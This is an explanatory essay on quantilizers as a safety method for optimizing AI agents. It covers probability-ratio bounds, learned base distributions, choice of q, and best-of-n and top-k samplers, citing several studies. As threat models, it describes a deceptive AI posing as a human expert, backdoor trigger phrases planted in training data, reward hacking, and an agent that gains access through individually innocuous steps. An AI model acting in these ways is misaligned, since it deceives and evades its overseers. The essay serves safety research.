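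The care people take to avoid a harm could reveal its size. Suppose a slip always leads to the same harm and is certain if no care is taken. Each extra level of care costs 1 and halves the chance of a slip. Somebody who weighs these sensibly and stops at level 10 must put the harm at between about 1,000 and 2,000, since otherwise they would have stopped sooner or gone further. Their choice gives an estimate of the harm even if they have never slipped.

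When a person played the interactive version of the game, they didn't follow the optimal policy exactly, so an estimate made this way would be rough. People's care also reveals only the dangers they know about. A trader who doesn't know that an order could trigger a crash will place it without hesitating.

### A model trained on the record

A model trained on human actions can propose actions in situations that the record of those actions doesn't cover. The designer then has to trust that the model resembles the people closely enough, including on actions they almost never take.

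Suppose that the probability of any event under γ differs from its probability under τ by at most δ. If a bad event has probability τ(E) among the trusted people, then its probability under the model is at most τ(E) + δ. The quantilizer raises it by a factor of at most 1/q:

quantilizer's probability of E ≤ γ(E)/q ≤ (τ(E) + δ)/q.

Let δ = 0.001 and q = 0.01. Even if the trusted people never do the bad thing, the quantilizer may do it up to 10% of the time. If they do it once in a million actions, the limit is 10.01%, so almost all of it comes from the model's error. This worst case happens when the whole error falls on harmful actions that score well on the proxy. Lowering the limit to 0.01% at the same q would require a δ of about one in a million.

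A δ of 0.001 is very hard to notice. If a judge sees one action that is equally likely to come from the model or from the people, even the best possible judge will guess its source correctly at most 50.05% of the time. Almost anyone would accept that as proof of a perfect imitation.

Ordinary training doesn't remove this error either. Imitation training typically rewards a model for giving high probability to what the people did. A model that copies them perfectly 99.9% of the time and does something they never do the other 0.1% has a loss only about 0.001 nats per action higher than a perfect copy's. The difference is the same whether the extra behaviour is a typing error or an action that crashes a market.

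If no action costs more than M, the expected cost under γ is at most the expected cost under τ plus δ × M. With M = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.001, the model's errors may add up to 1,000 to ε, and so up to 100,000 to the quantilizer's bound of ε/q when q = 0.01. If costs are unbounded, a bound on δ does not bound expected cost.

A limit on the ratio between the two distributions is much more useful. Suppose γ never gives any action more than r times its probability under τ. The quantilizer gives an action a probability of at most γ(a)/q, which is at most (r/q) × τ(a), so the original proof applies with τ in place of γ and r/q in place of 1/q. If r = 2 and q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 200 times that of the trusted people, for every non-negative cost function and however large the costs. If the trusted people cause an event one time in a million, the quantilizer causes it at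 most one time in 5,000.

Only errors that give an action too much probability matter here. If the model gives too little probability to something the people often do, the quantilizer may become less useful, but r doesn't change unless the model moves that probability to dangerous actions. Filtering therefore raises r fairly little. If a designer samples the trusted people's actions and discards the 20% that look worst to a reviewer, the remaining actions become more probable by a factor of 1/0.8, so r is 1.25. That increase is worth accepting if the reviewer catches most of the harm.

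However, r is much harder to establish than δ. If the model gives any probability to an action that the people would never take, r is infinite. Language models give some probability to nearly everything, because they build their output from small pieces of text called tokens and normally give every possible next token at least a tiny probability. A more realistic assumption allows both kinds of error, so that γ(E) ≤ r × τ(E) + δ for every event. The quantilizer's probability is then at most (r × τ(E) + δ)/q. If r = 2, δ is one in a million, q = 0.01 and the people cause a bad event one time in a million, this bound is 0.0003.

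An imitator can avoid overestimating an action's probability by deliberately underestimating it. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that does this and uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator for help, which makes it possible to bound the chance of events that would have been unlikely under the demonstrator. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), a Bayesian imitator without this caution makes a weaker base because an optimizer can exploit strange possibilities that the imitator can't confidently rule out.

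### A prompted language model

The easiest way to get a base distribution that covers almost any task is to take a language model trained on a large body of human text and prompt it to act as a careful person. Here τ is how a careful person would behave, and γ is what the model writes when prompted to act as one. No demonstrator has approved the model's outputs, so the designer is trusting the training text and the model's response to the prompt.

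The model's training text comes from many unknown authors. If a share m of its responses to the prompt resembles the work of untrustworthy authors, the effect is the same as an error of δ = m. A share of one in a thousand is enough to produce the 10% figure above if the plans in those responses score well on the proxy.

Planted behaviour is even harder to allow for. Suppose someone slips text into the training data so that the model responds harmfully whenever a certain phrase is in the prompt. If the phrase occurs in one ordinary prompt in a million, 10,000 test prompts miss it 99% of the time, just as 10,000 draws miss the rare cost. But γ is a distribution for the agent's current situation, including the prompt. Once the phrase is there, the harmful response may have a probability close to 1, and a quantilizer gives no protection against it. An average over ordinary prompts therefore doesn't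 bound the expected cost when an attacker chooses when the phrase appears.

Jermyn worries about a model that nobody has tampered with. He starts from a prompt telling the model that it is a good person who wants to accomplish some task and is about to describe how. The model probably writes what a good person would write, but it might instead write as someone who wrongly believes they are good, since such a person also fits the prompt. A single draw from this base is about as safe as a random good person and no more capable, so it is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry.

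There are two ways to get more out of the model, and Jermyn argues that both make it more dangerous. One is to ask it to play an extremely capable good person. It may then play a biologist whose beneficial invention inadvertently makes engineered pandemics more likely. Jermyn notes that any real person of such ability would pose the same risk.

Another option is to draw many samples from a model that imitates a human biologist and keep the best one, which amounts to quantilizing with a small q. The simulated author may then be a biologist more capable than anyone likely to exist, or an ordinary biologist having the best insight of their life. Worse, it may be a deceptive AI pretending to be a good human biologist. This risk grows as selection reaches less likely authors.

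The event version of the bound limits the probability of this last danger. If the model writes as a deceptive AI once in 100,000 draws, a 0.001-quantilizer does so at most 1% of the time. It may well come close to that limit, because a clever deceiver would presumably write plans that score very well. Jermyn is therefore right that the danger grows with selection, but the bound limits how fast. The rate of one in 100,000 is invented for illustration, because nobody knows the real one.

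Prompting for greater ability also loosens the bound. If one careful person in a thousand is as capable as the prompt specifies, even an ideal model samples only from that thousandth. A plan may then be up to 1,000 times as likely as it is among careful people in general, so r = 1,000. A 0.01-quantilizer built on this base multiplies that by up to 1/q = 100, which gives a cap of 100,000 relative to careful people. Quoting only the 1/q leaves out the factor of 1,000 from the prompt.

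Jermyn concludes that quantilizers don't make generative models much more useful for alignment. They add only a little optimization and require a lot of computation, and he suspects that using a bigger model would be more competitive. He is tentative about this because he couldn't follow Taylor's argument for "targeted impact", a variant that is supposed to avoid the trade-off between power and safety by requiring low impact only within a restricted domain. It seemed to him to produce the same algorithm as before.

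One commenter disagrees with the post about the purpose of quantilizers, saying they are meant to be safer than agents that aren't built on generative models at all, and that they suit cases where the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't need much filtering. The commenter expects the statistical trade-off between filtering and safety to matter little compared with the danger that the training distribution was never safe. The arithmetic above supports this, because the designer chooses the factor of 1/q, while the model's rate of harmful output is unknown and, if the harm is rare and severe, nearly impossible to measure by sampling.

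The reply also suggests avoiding the extra computation by training a second model on the filtered outputs. If the second model's probabilities differ from the quantilizer's by at most δ, its chance of a bad event is at most γ(E)/q + δ. The reply doesn't mention that this new error isn't divided by q, because it comes after the selection, as long as nobody selects again from the second model's outputs.

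Another commenter proposes doing that repeatedly. If the training data includes a reward for each episode, a designer can build a quantilizer by prompting the model for an episode with a reward in the top 5% of that data. The model's own episodes then go back into the training data, so the reward that counts as good gradually rises. A designer could keep asking for the work of a pretty good biologist as the standard for pretty good biology rises, and never ask for the world's best biologist. Jermyn grants that this gradual route might avoid a sudden switch from simulating humans to simulating a deceptive AI, but this doesn't reassure him much, because he finds it plausible that a continuous path leads from an average human to a very dangerous model.

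The ratio r shows how quickly such a path can move away from the trusted behaviour. If each round keeps the better half of the outputs and a new model learns to copy them exactly, each model gives an action at most twice the probability that the previous one did. Although each round discards only half the outputs, after ten rounds an action can be up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable as it was originally, the same limit as for a single quantilizer with q of about 0.001. Errors in copying can raise the probability further, and later rounds of selection multiply them too.

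## Choosing q and the unit of choice

A designer with an upper estimate of ε can use the bound to find the smallest allowable q. If t is the largest acceptable expected cost, ε/q must be at most t, so q must be at least ε/t.

Suppose the only cost is a catastrophe, which counts as 1, so the expected cost is the probability of catastrophe. If a draw from the base distribution causes one with probability one in a million, and the designer accepts a probability of one in 10,000, q must be at least 0.000001/0.0001 = 0.01.

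Now suppose the agent has 1,000 such tasks. With q = 0.01 on each, the expected number of catastrophes is up to 0.1. If the designer meant to allow one chance in 10,000 for the whole job, the allowance per task is one in ten million. Meeting that limit would require a q of at least 10, but q can't exceed 1. Even an imitator (q = 1) would be too dangerous, because 1,000 ordinary draws have an expected cost of 0.001, ten times the allowance for the job. That allowance covers only one task at q = 0.01, or 100 tasks at q = 1. To do all 1,000 tasks at q = 0.01, the designer needs a base distribution that causes the catastrophe at most once in a billion draws.

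The ε in this rule has to include the errors of a learned base. In the earlier example of a model with r = 2 and δ at one in a million, ε is three in a million, so the smallest permitted q rises from 0.01 to 0.03.

Usefulness sets an upper limit on q. Suppose ordinary people succeed at a task with probability p, and the proxy ranks every success above every failure. A q-quantilizer then succeeds with probability p/q if q is greater than p, and always succeeds otherwise. If people succeed one time in 50, any q up to 0.02 makes success certain, and going below 0.02 only adds risk. If ε is one in a million, q = 0.02 keeps the risk to at most half of what the designer allows. If ε is three in a million, no q makes success certain within the allowed risk, and the best the agent can do is succeed two times in three.

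### When the top fraction contains the harm

Hidden cost often rises with proxy utility only at the top of the ranking. Suppose 90% of ordinary actions are mediocre and score 10, 9.9% are skilled and score 50, and the remaining 0.1% exploit a flaw in the proxy, score 100 and do great damage.

| q | Mediocre | Skilled | Harmful | Average proxy utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 19.8% | 0.2% | 18.1 |
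| 0.1 | 0% | 99% | 1% | 50.5 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 55 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100 |

With q = 0.5 the agent is safe but hardly better than an imitator, and with q = 0.001 it only does harm. A q of about 0.1 is right, but the designer can't tell that from the scores, because the average proxy utility keeps rising as q falls. If there were no skilled actions and only harmful ones scored well, no q would help, and the designer would need a better proxy.

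One alternative is to keep every action that scores within, say, 10% of the best available score, however few there are. This avoids mediocre actions, but here it keeps only the harmful ones.

That alternative works much better if the designer caps the proxy. Suppose the task is to make one paperclip, extra paperclips add nothing to the score, and the designer leaves steel, tools and a robot arm within reach, so that a safe way to get the full score almost certainly exists. Skilled and harmful actions in the table now both score 50. If tied actions share probability in proportion to γ, the agent does harm 1% of the time at q = 0.1 and at every smaller q. The designer relies on people to predict whether ordinary, safe actions can reach the cap. People predict this fairly well for paperclips, and less well for tasks nobody has done before.

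### Deriving q from the proxy's known error

Someone has to supply the tolerance t. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen objects that designers don't know the cost function or how much cost is too much. Gillen proposes calculating the right amount of optimization from evidence about how accurate the proxy is on ordinary plans.

In the simplest case, the designer knows a limit ε on the proxy's average overestimate of true utility under γ. The quantilizer's expected true utility is then at least its expected proxy utility minus ε/q, and the designer can pick the q that makes this lower bound highest.

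You can find the q that gives the highest minimum by going down the ranking and adding plans as long as the next plan's proxy utility is higher than the current minimum. The minimum is the γ-weighted sum of the kept plans' proxy utilities, minus ε, all divided by q. Adding a plan therefore raises the minimum only if the plan's proxy utility is above it, just as a new exam mark raises an average only if the mark is above the average.

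In the trading example, traders crash the market one time in 10,000, so ε is 100 dollars. If the agent keeps only the crash, the guaranteed minimum is −910,000 dollars. Adding the earnings-forecast plan raises it to about 17,700. The next plan, buying neglected small firms, scores 15,000, which is below that minimum, so the designer leaves it out and sets q at about 0.04. The earlier choice of q = 0.2 guaranteed 14,600.

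With the original traders, one in a hundred of whom would crash the market, ε is 10,000 dollars. The same procedure then chooses q = 0.95, which keeps nearly all of the base distribution. The minimum there is a loss of about 2,700 dollars, so the designer should leave this agent switched off.

Gillen's full version uses a probability distribution over each plan's true value instead of a single score. The evidence about the proxy is a *generalization bound*, which limits the average error on new cases that resemble the training cases. The error on a plan is large when the distribution gave a low probability to the plan's true value. Gillen shifts this error so that it is never negative, and the usual argument then limits its average under the new policy to 1/q times its average under the base distribution. This limit leaves a set of utility functions that could still be the true one. The agent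 chooses the policy with the best worst-case result over this set, so it optimizes harder as the evidence about the proxy improves.

The simplest way to get such a bound is to test the proxy on labelled examples not used in training, then add a margin for sampling error. Bounds from theory alone can be much looser. Gillen cites one that limits a handwritten-digit classifier's error to about 16%, when its estimated true error is 1.8%. In the simple version above, overestimating ε ninefold makes the penalty ε/q nine times as large at every q, which pushes the designer towards imitation. The shift also loosens the bound a lot if the agent is confident about its values.

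Underestimating ε is much worse. Suppose the designer tests the proxy on 10,000 plans from the more careful traders. There is about a 37% chance that none of them is the crash, in which case the proxy looks perfect. If the designer then sets ε to zero, the procedure stops after the first plan, and the agent crashes the market every time. A designer who derives q from the proxy's error doesn't have to choose t, but estimating ε is still difficult.

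Gillen accepts that the method allows strong optimization only when certainty about values is very high, and that people will be tempted to bypass this limit on an agent's abilities.

### What counts as one choice

The cap of 1/q applies to a single draw. If an agent quantilizes each of T steps separately, the caps multiply, and a sequence of steps can be up to (1/q)^T times as likely as it is under γ. With q = 0.5 and 20 steps, that factor is 2²⁰, or about a million.

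Suppose an ordinary trader places 20 orders in a row, with a 50% chance of selling at each one, and 20 sales together set off a crash. Such a trader would cause the crash about once in a million attempts. An agent that quantilizes each order separately with q = 0.5, and whose proxy favours selling, would cause it every time. Checking the orders one at a time would reveal nothing unusual, because half of ordinary traders would have placed the same order.

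Very mild selection also compounds. A language model that quantilizes each of 1,000 tokens with q = 0.99 can make a passage about 23,000 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Keeping the overall factor to 100 would require q of about 0.79 at each of 20 steps, or 0.995 at each of 1,000.

If the agent ranks whole plans and draws one, the cap stays at 1/q however long the plan is. A 0.5-quantilizer over complete sets of 20 orders causes the crash with probability at most two in a million. However, the agent must score a plan before carrying out any of it, so it must predict how the whole plan would turn out. If the surroundings can change along the way, the plan also has to specify how to respond, which makes it a policy.

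A two-round game shows how much the unit of choice matters. In each round, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. Under γ, each number is independent and uniform. Let q be 0.125. An agent that quantilizes each round separately always names two numbers above 0.875. This happens one time in 64 under γ, so any harm that only such pairs cause becomes 64 times as likely. An agent that quantilizes pairs draws from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and no pair becomes more than 8 times as likely. The average total score is 1.875 for the first agent, 1.67 for the second, and 1 under γ.

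Gillen points out that drawing a long plan all at once is impractical, because the agent has to react to events and because it is a poor way to find good plans. Gillen proposes drawing the steps one at a time instead, each from the plan-level quantilizer's distribution for that step given the steps already taken.

In the number game, the probability ratio of a first number is the chance that an ordinary second number would complete a top pair, divided by q. After a first number of 0.6, the second has to be at least 0.9, which happens one time in ten, so the ratio is 0.1/0.125 = 0.8. The agent then draws the second number uniformly between 0.9 and 1, with a ratio of 10. If the first number is 1, the ratios are 4 and 2. The product is 8 in both cases, even though the ratio of 10 is above 8. On a real task, it is hard to estimate how often an ordinary continuation would finish in the top fraction,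 and errors in that estimate can push the product above the cap.

Carey treats whole policies as the actions and adds up rewards over a whole episode. In the experiments, an imitator learned from only the best-scoring fraction q of recorded episodes, with q from 0.01 to 0.5. In Hopper, where the proxy rewards a simulated one-legged robot for leaning forward, the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation on the true goal of moving forward without falling. Larger values of q brought no substantial improvement. In the pinball game and in Mountain Car, where a car has to get out of a valley, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

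Part of the difficulty may be a shortage of data. Carey had 3,835 recorded episodes of Hopper, 901 of Mountain Car and 380 of pinball, so the top 1% is about 38, 9 and 4 episodes respectively. Choosing whole episodes keeps the cap from compounding across steps, but each episode provides only one example to rank. Pinball, which had the fewest episodes, was also the only one of the three tasks in which the theory gives the quantilizer a guarantee.

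### Repeated games

MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where an agent faces many similar decisions. Quantilizing over the whole sequence as a single choice loses most of the gain in expected utility, but if the agent quantilizes each decision separately, the bound on expected cost no longer holds for the sequence as a whole.

Suppose there are 100 independent games, and ordinary scores in each follow a bell curve. A 0.01-quantilizer playing one game scores on average 2.7 standard deviations above ordinary play. If it quantilizes all 100 games as a single choice, its total is also 2.7 standard deviations above the ordinary total. But the standard deviation of the total is only ten times that of one game, because good and bad luck largely cancel out, so the average gain per game is just 0.27 standard deviations. Over 10,000 games it is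 0.027, and the agent barely differs from ordinary play. If the agent instead quantilizes each game separately with q = 0.01, it keeps the full gain of 2.7 per game, but it can make a given combination of plays across 100 games up to 100¹⁰⁰ times as likely as under ordinary play.

If the harm in each game depends only on what the agent does in that game, the agent's expected cost is at most ε/q per game, and its expected total is at most 1/q times the total for ordinary play. The enormous cap matters only for harms that depend on a combination of actions across games.

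Harms of that sort are easy to miss. An agent might buy or sell one share every minute, with a base distribution γ that does each half the time. Another computer might record every purchase as a 0 and every sale as a 1, then run the record as a program after a million minutes. An agent choosing its trades for this purpose could write any program of that length, including a hostile AI. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under γ, so a designer who assumed that costs add up would conclude that the agent is at most twice as dangerous as random trading. This example is far-fetched, but the 20 sell orders violate the same assumption in an ordinary market.

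A compromise is to suppose that each situation the agent can get into has its own hidden cost, and that these costs add up over time. The designer then only needs to limit how much more often the agent gets into any situation than the trusted people do. If the list of situations is known and finite, an algorithm can find the best such policy in polynomial time. The protection depends on how the designer describes a situation. If the description includes the last 20 orders, the limit covers the crash. To cover the million trades, the description would have to include the entire record, and the agent would in effect be choosing whole plans again.

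Without such a limit, an agent that quantilizes again at every step may become an unaligned optimizer that acts through human-like moves. It could send 1,000 emails, each of which a conscientious employee might have written, that together gain it access no employee would ask for. The base distribution would still make each step look human, but it would no longer limit the combined effect of the steps.

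### Whether the bits are worth having

A more general objection is that quantilizers are either too weak to be useful or too strong to be safe. In this argument, selection is measured in bits, each of which halves the options left. Picking from the top 1% takes log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits, and picking from the top 0.1% takes about 10.

Suppose γ is a random distribution over strategies, in which a strategy that takes n bits to describe has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. Up to a constant number of extra bits, a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ then does as well as a perfect optimizer that can only use strategies of n bits or fewer:

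- The best n-bit strategy has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q can only choose that strategy or others at least as good.
- In a numbered list of random strategies, one of the first few times 2ⁿ almost certainly falls in the top 2⁻ⁿ. Writing down its number takes little more than n bits, so an optimizer with that allowance can use it.

If an optimizer that can choose only short strategies isn't an acceptable safety measure, the objection runs, a quantilizer isn't either.

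But the argument assumes a γ with no built-in skill, such as the uniform distribution. A γ that imitates people already has most of the skill. If people operating a robot by joystick make coffee half the time, a quantilizer over their attempts with q = 0.25 succeeds every time, using only 2 bits of selection.

Harm can also be measured in bits. A catastrophe that γ causes one time in a million takes about 20 bits to select. A quantilizer with 6.6 bits falls 13.3 bits short, which corresponds to the one chance in 10,000 from the start of this section. The objection is right about tasks that need nearly as many bits as the catastrophe, but when success takes far fewer, a q can be both useful and reasonably safe.

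The gain from extra bits also tends to fall off quickly. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, q = 0.01 gives an average score 2.7 standard deviations above the base distribution's mean, and q = 0.000001 gives 4.9. The smaller q multiplies the possible harm by 10,000 but less than doubles the gain. It also takes far more computing if the agent works by drawing samples, since log(1/q) bits take about 1/q samples, according to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*.

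So the method suits tasks for which slightly better than ordinary performance is enough. Gillen suggests, as a rough intuition not to be trusted too far, that a 0.001-quantilizer over human actions is about as intelligent as a one-in-a-thousand person. That could be valuable for work that capable people sometimes get right, such as finding a bug in a program, especially if a computer can do it quickly. It helps little with problems nobody has solved. If one expert proposal in a billion would work, q has to be about one in a billion for reliable success, and the bound then doesn't limit the risk of a catastrophe that the base distribution causes once in a million draws.

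## Building the sampler

A quantilizer, as defined, sorts every available action. That is feasible for ten trading plans, but not for all the texts a language model could write. A practical sampler draws some actions from γ, scores them and chooses among them. The cap on its probability ratio depends on how it chooses.

### Choosing at random from the best k of n

The sampler draws n actions from γ, scores each one with the proxy utility, and returns one of the top k uniformly at random. Choosing from the top 10 of 1,000 approximates a 0.01-quantilizer. Even when n is small, the bound holds exactly, so the sampler is at most n/k times as likely to return any given action as γ is.

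To prove this, take any action a. The sampler can only return a if at least one of the n draws is a. Each draw is a with probability γ(a), and the sampler returns that particular draw with probability at most 1/k. Adding this up over the n draws gives

π(a) ≤ n × γ(a) × (1/k) = (n/k) γ(a).

The sampler returns any action with at most n/k times its probability under γ, so its expected cost is at most (n/k)ε. For the top 10 of 1,000 draws, that is 100ε, the same bound as for an exact 0.01-quantilizer. No cap on the probability ratio smaller than n/k holds in general. Suppose action a has the highest score and is so rare under γ that it almost never appears twice among the n draws. Whenever it appears, it is in the top k, so the sampler returns it with probability 1/k. Its probability ratio therefore approaches n/k as its probability under γ approaches zero.

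The proof needs each draw to follow γ, and no draw to have more than a 1/k chance of being the one returned. It doesn't matter how the scores are calculated or how ties are broken, and the draws don't even have to be independent. But some ordinary engineering choices break the two conditions:

- Language models often run with a setting that drops the least likely next tokens. If it drops up to 10% of the probability at each step, the remaining tokens become up to 1.11 times as probable, and over 1,000 tokens the factor can reach about 10⁴⁵. The designer should define γ with this setting on, and estimate ε the same way.
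- A filter may remove invalid plans and leave fewer than k. If the sampler then picks from what is left, some draws have more than a 1/k chance. It should return nothing instead.
- An operator who rejects the output and runs the sampler again, up to five times in all, raises the cap to 5n/k.

The sampler does differ from an exact quantilizer in usefulness. When it picks from the top 10 of 1,000 draws, it returns an action from outside the top 1% of γ about 12% of the time. With the top 100 of 10,000 draws, this falls to about 4%. The average score percentile is only slightly lower, at 99.45 for the top 10 of 1,000 compared with 99.5 for the exact quantilizer.

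Sriraman and Block (2026) derive the same sampler in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, without citing Taylor. They maximize expected proxy score while penalizing any probability above M times the original. When the penalty is large enough, the best distribution is the original restricted to its top 1/M by score, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. To sample from it approximately, they draw N outputs and return a random one of the top N/M, rounded up.

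The paper states that this sampler's probability for any event is within 1/N of the exact quantilizer's. That is too strong, since the 12% figure above is for N = 1,000, where 1/N is 0.1%. The proof supports a weaker claim, that the average percentile is within 1/N of the exact quantilizer's.

Sriraman and Block also show how the cap affects reward hacking. They measure how bad a proxy is by how often it disagrees with the true reward about which of two ordinary outputs is better. Under a cap of M, these disagreements become at most M times as common, which is the usual bound on expected cost with a wrong ranking as the cost. More draws don't weaken the guarantee, as long as the designer keeps the same fraction of them. The paper is purely theoretical, and they expect most people to go on returning the single best output.

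### Best-of-n

Best-of-n returns the draw with the highest proxy utility. It is the procedure above with k = 1, so its cap is n.

Its KL divergence is also easy to calculate if no two actions have the same score. Let u be an action's score percentile, written as a number from 0 to 1. Under γ, every value of u is equally likely. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use the fact that under best-of-n, u has density n × uⁿ⁻¹. This density is also the probability ratio of an action at percentile u, so the KL divergence is the average of its logarithm:

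ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

because ln u averages −1/n under best-of-n. A q-quantilizer gives every action it keeps a ratio of 1/q when no threshold action has to be split, so its KL divergence is ln(1/q).

| Sampler | Cap | Average score percentile | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 100 | 99.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 100 | 99.5 | 4.6 |
| Best-of-199 | 199 | 99.5 | 4.3 |
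| 0.027-quantilizer | 37 | 98.7 | 3.6 |

At a cap of 100, the quantilizer scores better than best-of-n. At a KL divergence of 3.6 nats, best-of-n scores better, but its cap is nearly three times the quantilizer's. Anyone who wants the bound on expected cost should compare samplers at the same cap.

In the trading example, best-of-5 has the same cap as the 0.2-quantilizer. It sets off the crash 4.9% of the time, compared with 5% for the quantilizer, and its expected profit is about 17,300 dollars, compared with 19,000.

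Ties in the proxy score lower the KL divergence. If the proxy only marks each plan as a pass or a fail, and a tenth of ordinary plans pass, best-of-100 almost always returns an ordinary passing plan. Its KL divergence from the base distribution is then about 2.3 nats, compared with 3.6 without ties, and no plan becomes more than about ten times as likely as under the base distribution.

### What happens as n grows

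In best-of-n, drawing more samples makes the pool more likely to contain something good, but also raises the cap. Choosing at random from the top tenth of the pool lets the pool grow without raising the cap. In the earlier example, 90% of ordinary actions are mediocre, 9.9% are skilled and 0.1% exploit a flaw in the proxy.

| Sampler | Cap | Mediocre | Skilled | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 35% | 64% | 1% |
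| Best-of-100 | 100 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 1,000 | 0% | 37% | 63% |
| Random one of the top 10 of 100 | 10 | 12% | 87% | 1% |
| Random one of the top 100 of 1,000 | 10 | 4% | 95% | 1% |

With best-of-n, the share of skilled actions rises and then falls as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues found this pattern in language models. They used 12,600 responses from a small model to each of 1,000 prompts and treated an established reward model as the true reward. They then trained much smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, sometimes with a quarter of the labels flipped. In some runs, the true reward of the selected responses rose with n and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. In others, the proxy was so poor that it was best not to select at all.

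Another constructed case used a proxy that was perfect except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. Even when the error affected only the top 5%, a softer selection rule got about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached roughly 50.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the expected true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, whatever the true reward is. The theorem is false as printed. Suppose the true reward is 1 for actions between the 60th and 80th proxy score percentiles and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for everything else. The expected true reward is 0.20 at n = 1, 0.30 at n = 3, 0.03 at n = 25 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so it has two turning points. The claim holds for best-of-n if the true reward itself rises and falls at most once as the proxy score increases. In general, a designer who has found one peak can't assume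 there are no further turns.

The effect is weaker in robotics. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, tested a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements of a simulated robot arm. The model proposes n short movements, a simulator predicts how safe and useful each would be, and the robot carries out the one with the best prediction for five steps before choosing again. The researchers added errors to the simulator used for prediction, such as misjudging object positions by about 10 centimetres, and ran 60 task cases ten times each.

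Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of simulator error, going from n = 1 to n = 75 raised the rate of safe task completion from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered the rate of safety violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator, violations fell to 4.5%. The errors therefore removed most of the safety benefit of selection, but selection still did no harm on average. It did increase violations in some groups of tasks, which the paper highlights because they show the effect. In one, violations rose from 10% to 18% between n = 30 and n = 75, with 50 runs at each setting.

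Khattar and colleagues also counted how often the robot would choose a movement that the simulator wrongly predicted to be safe. With noisy object positions, this rose from 95 choices at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75. The cap rose fifteenfold, but the mistakes rose by a factor of 1.7, far below the worst case. The cap of 75 applies to each selection separately, though, and a run of 200 steps can involve 40 selections.

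### Softer ways to choose from the pool

Both groups tried drawing from the pool at random, with weights that grow exponentially with the score at a rate set by a parameter λ. In the robot experiments, a well-chosen λ raised safe completion at n = 75 by about four percentage points when the simulator's error was in the arm's response, and by about one point when the error was in positions.

Soft selection has a cap below n only if the scores are bounded. If they run from 0 to 1, a single draw's weight is at most e^λ/(e^λ + n − 1), so the cap is at most n times that, or about 7 for n = 100 and λ = 2. If the scores are unbounded, one draw with an enormous score can get nearly all the weight, and the cap is n. The top-k rule avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

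Khalaf and colleagues also propose drawing a random number of samples, one plus a Poisson-distributed number with mean μ, and returning the best. The cap is then μ + 1, the average number of draws. They designed this rule to get nearly the highest possible score for a given KL divergence, so it suits a designer who wants to limit KL divergence better than one who wants a cap.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps best-of-n but subtracts a penalty from the score of any response that looks unusual, since reward models tend to be accurate only on typical ones. If the penalty is large enough wherever the reward model overrates a response, the reduced score never exceeds the true reward. This could work much better than random selection, because it avoids bad responses, while random selection only limits how often they occur. But it needs an uncertainty estimate that detects every kind of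 overrating, which the quantilizer's bound does not require.

No published experiment seems to have run a language model as a quantilizer, with a stated base distribution, a random choice from the top fraction and a measured ε. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* only proposes a procedure, which returns the top output from many samples. This is best-of-n, although its cap is the same as a quantilizer's with q = 1/n. An existing best-of-n system could be turned into an approximate quantilizer with very little code, by drawing ten times as many samples and returning a random one of the top ten. The cap would stay the same and the average score would go up, but the system would need ten times as much computing.

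### Accepting the first draw above a threshold

A sampler can avoid ranking a pool by drawing from γ until an action scores above some threshold, then returning that action. If the threshold is where the top fraction q begins, this is a q-quantilizer. The sampler may need to accept an action that scores exactly at the threshold only some of the time. In the trading example with q = 0.2, it should accept the price-gap plan half the time, because only half of that plan's probability fits in the top fifth.

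The threshold is an estimate, and errors in it change the cap. Let p be the fraction of γ that actually passes the threshold. The sampler makes each passing action 1/p times as likely as it is under γ, so the cap is 1/p, regardless of the q the designer intended.

Suppose the designer scores 1,000 draws and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score, aiming for a cap of 100. In 95% of such attempts, chance in the draws will put p between about 0.48% and 1.7%, so the real cap will be between 59 and 208. With 10,000 draws and the hundredth-highest score, the range is about 83 to 123. Because the sampler reuses the threshold, setting it too high raises the cap for every later output. Drawing a fresh pool for each output avoids this.

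The error can be far larger if the threshold comes from a different situation. One ordinary plan in 100 might reach the threshold in a quiet market, but only one in 10,000 during a panic. The cap then rises from 100 to 10,000 without any change to the program. The sampler also takes 10,000 draws on average instead of 100, so logging the number of draws would make the problem visible.

If the sampler stops after L draws, no action can be more than L times as likely as under γ, by the proof for best-of-n. A limit of 200 draws therefore keeps the cap at or below 200, even if the threshold is badly wrong. If the sampler reaches the limit without accepting an action, it should do something known to be harmless, such as asking a person.

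Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) built an agent of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. The reward it observes is wrong in a few states of its environment, for example because a sensor fails there. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. In effect, its base distribution is uniform over states.

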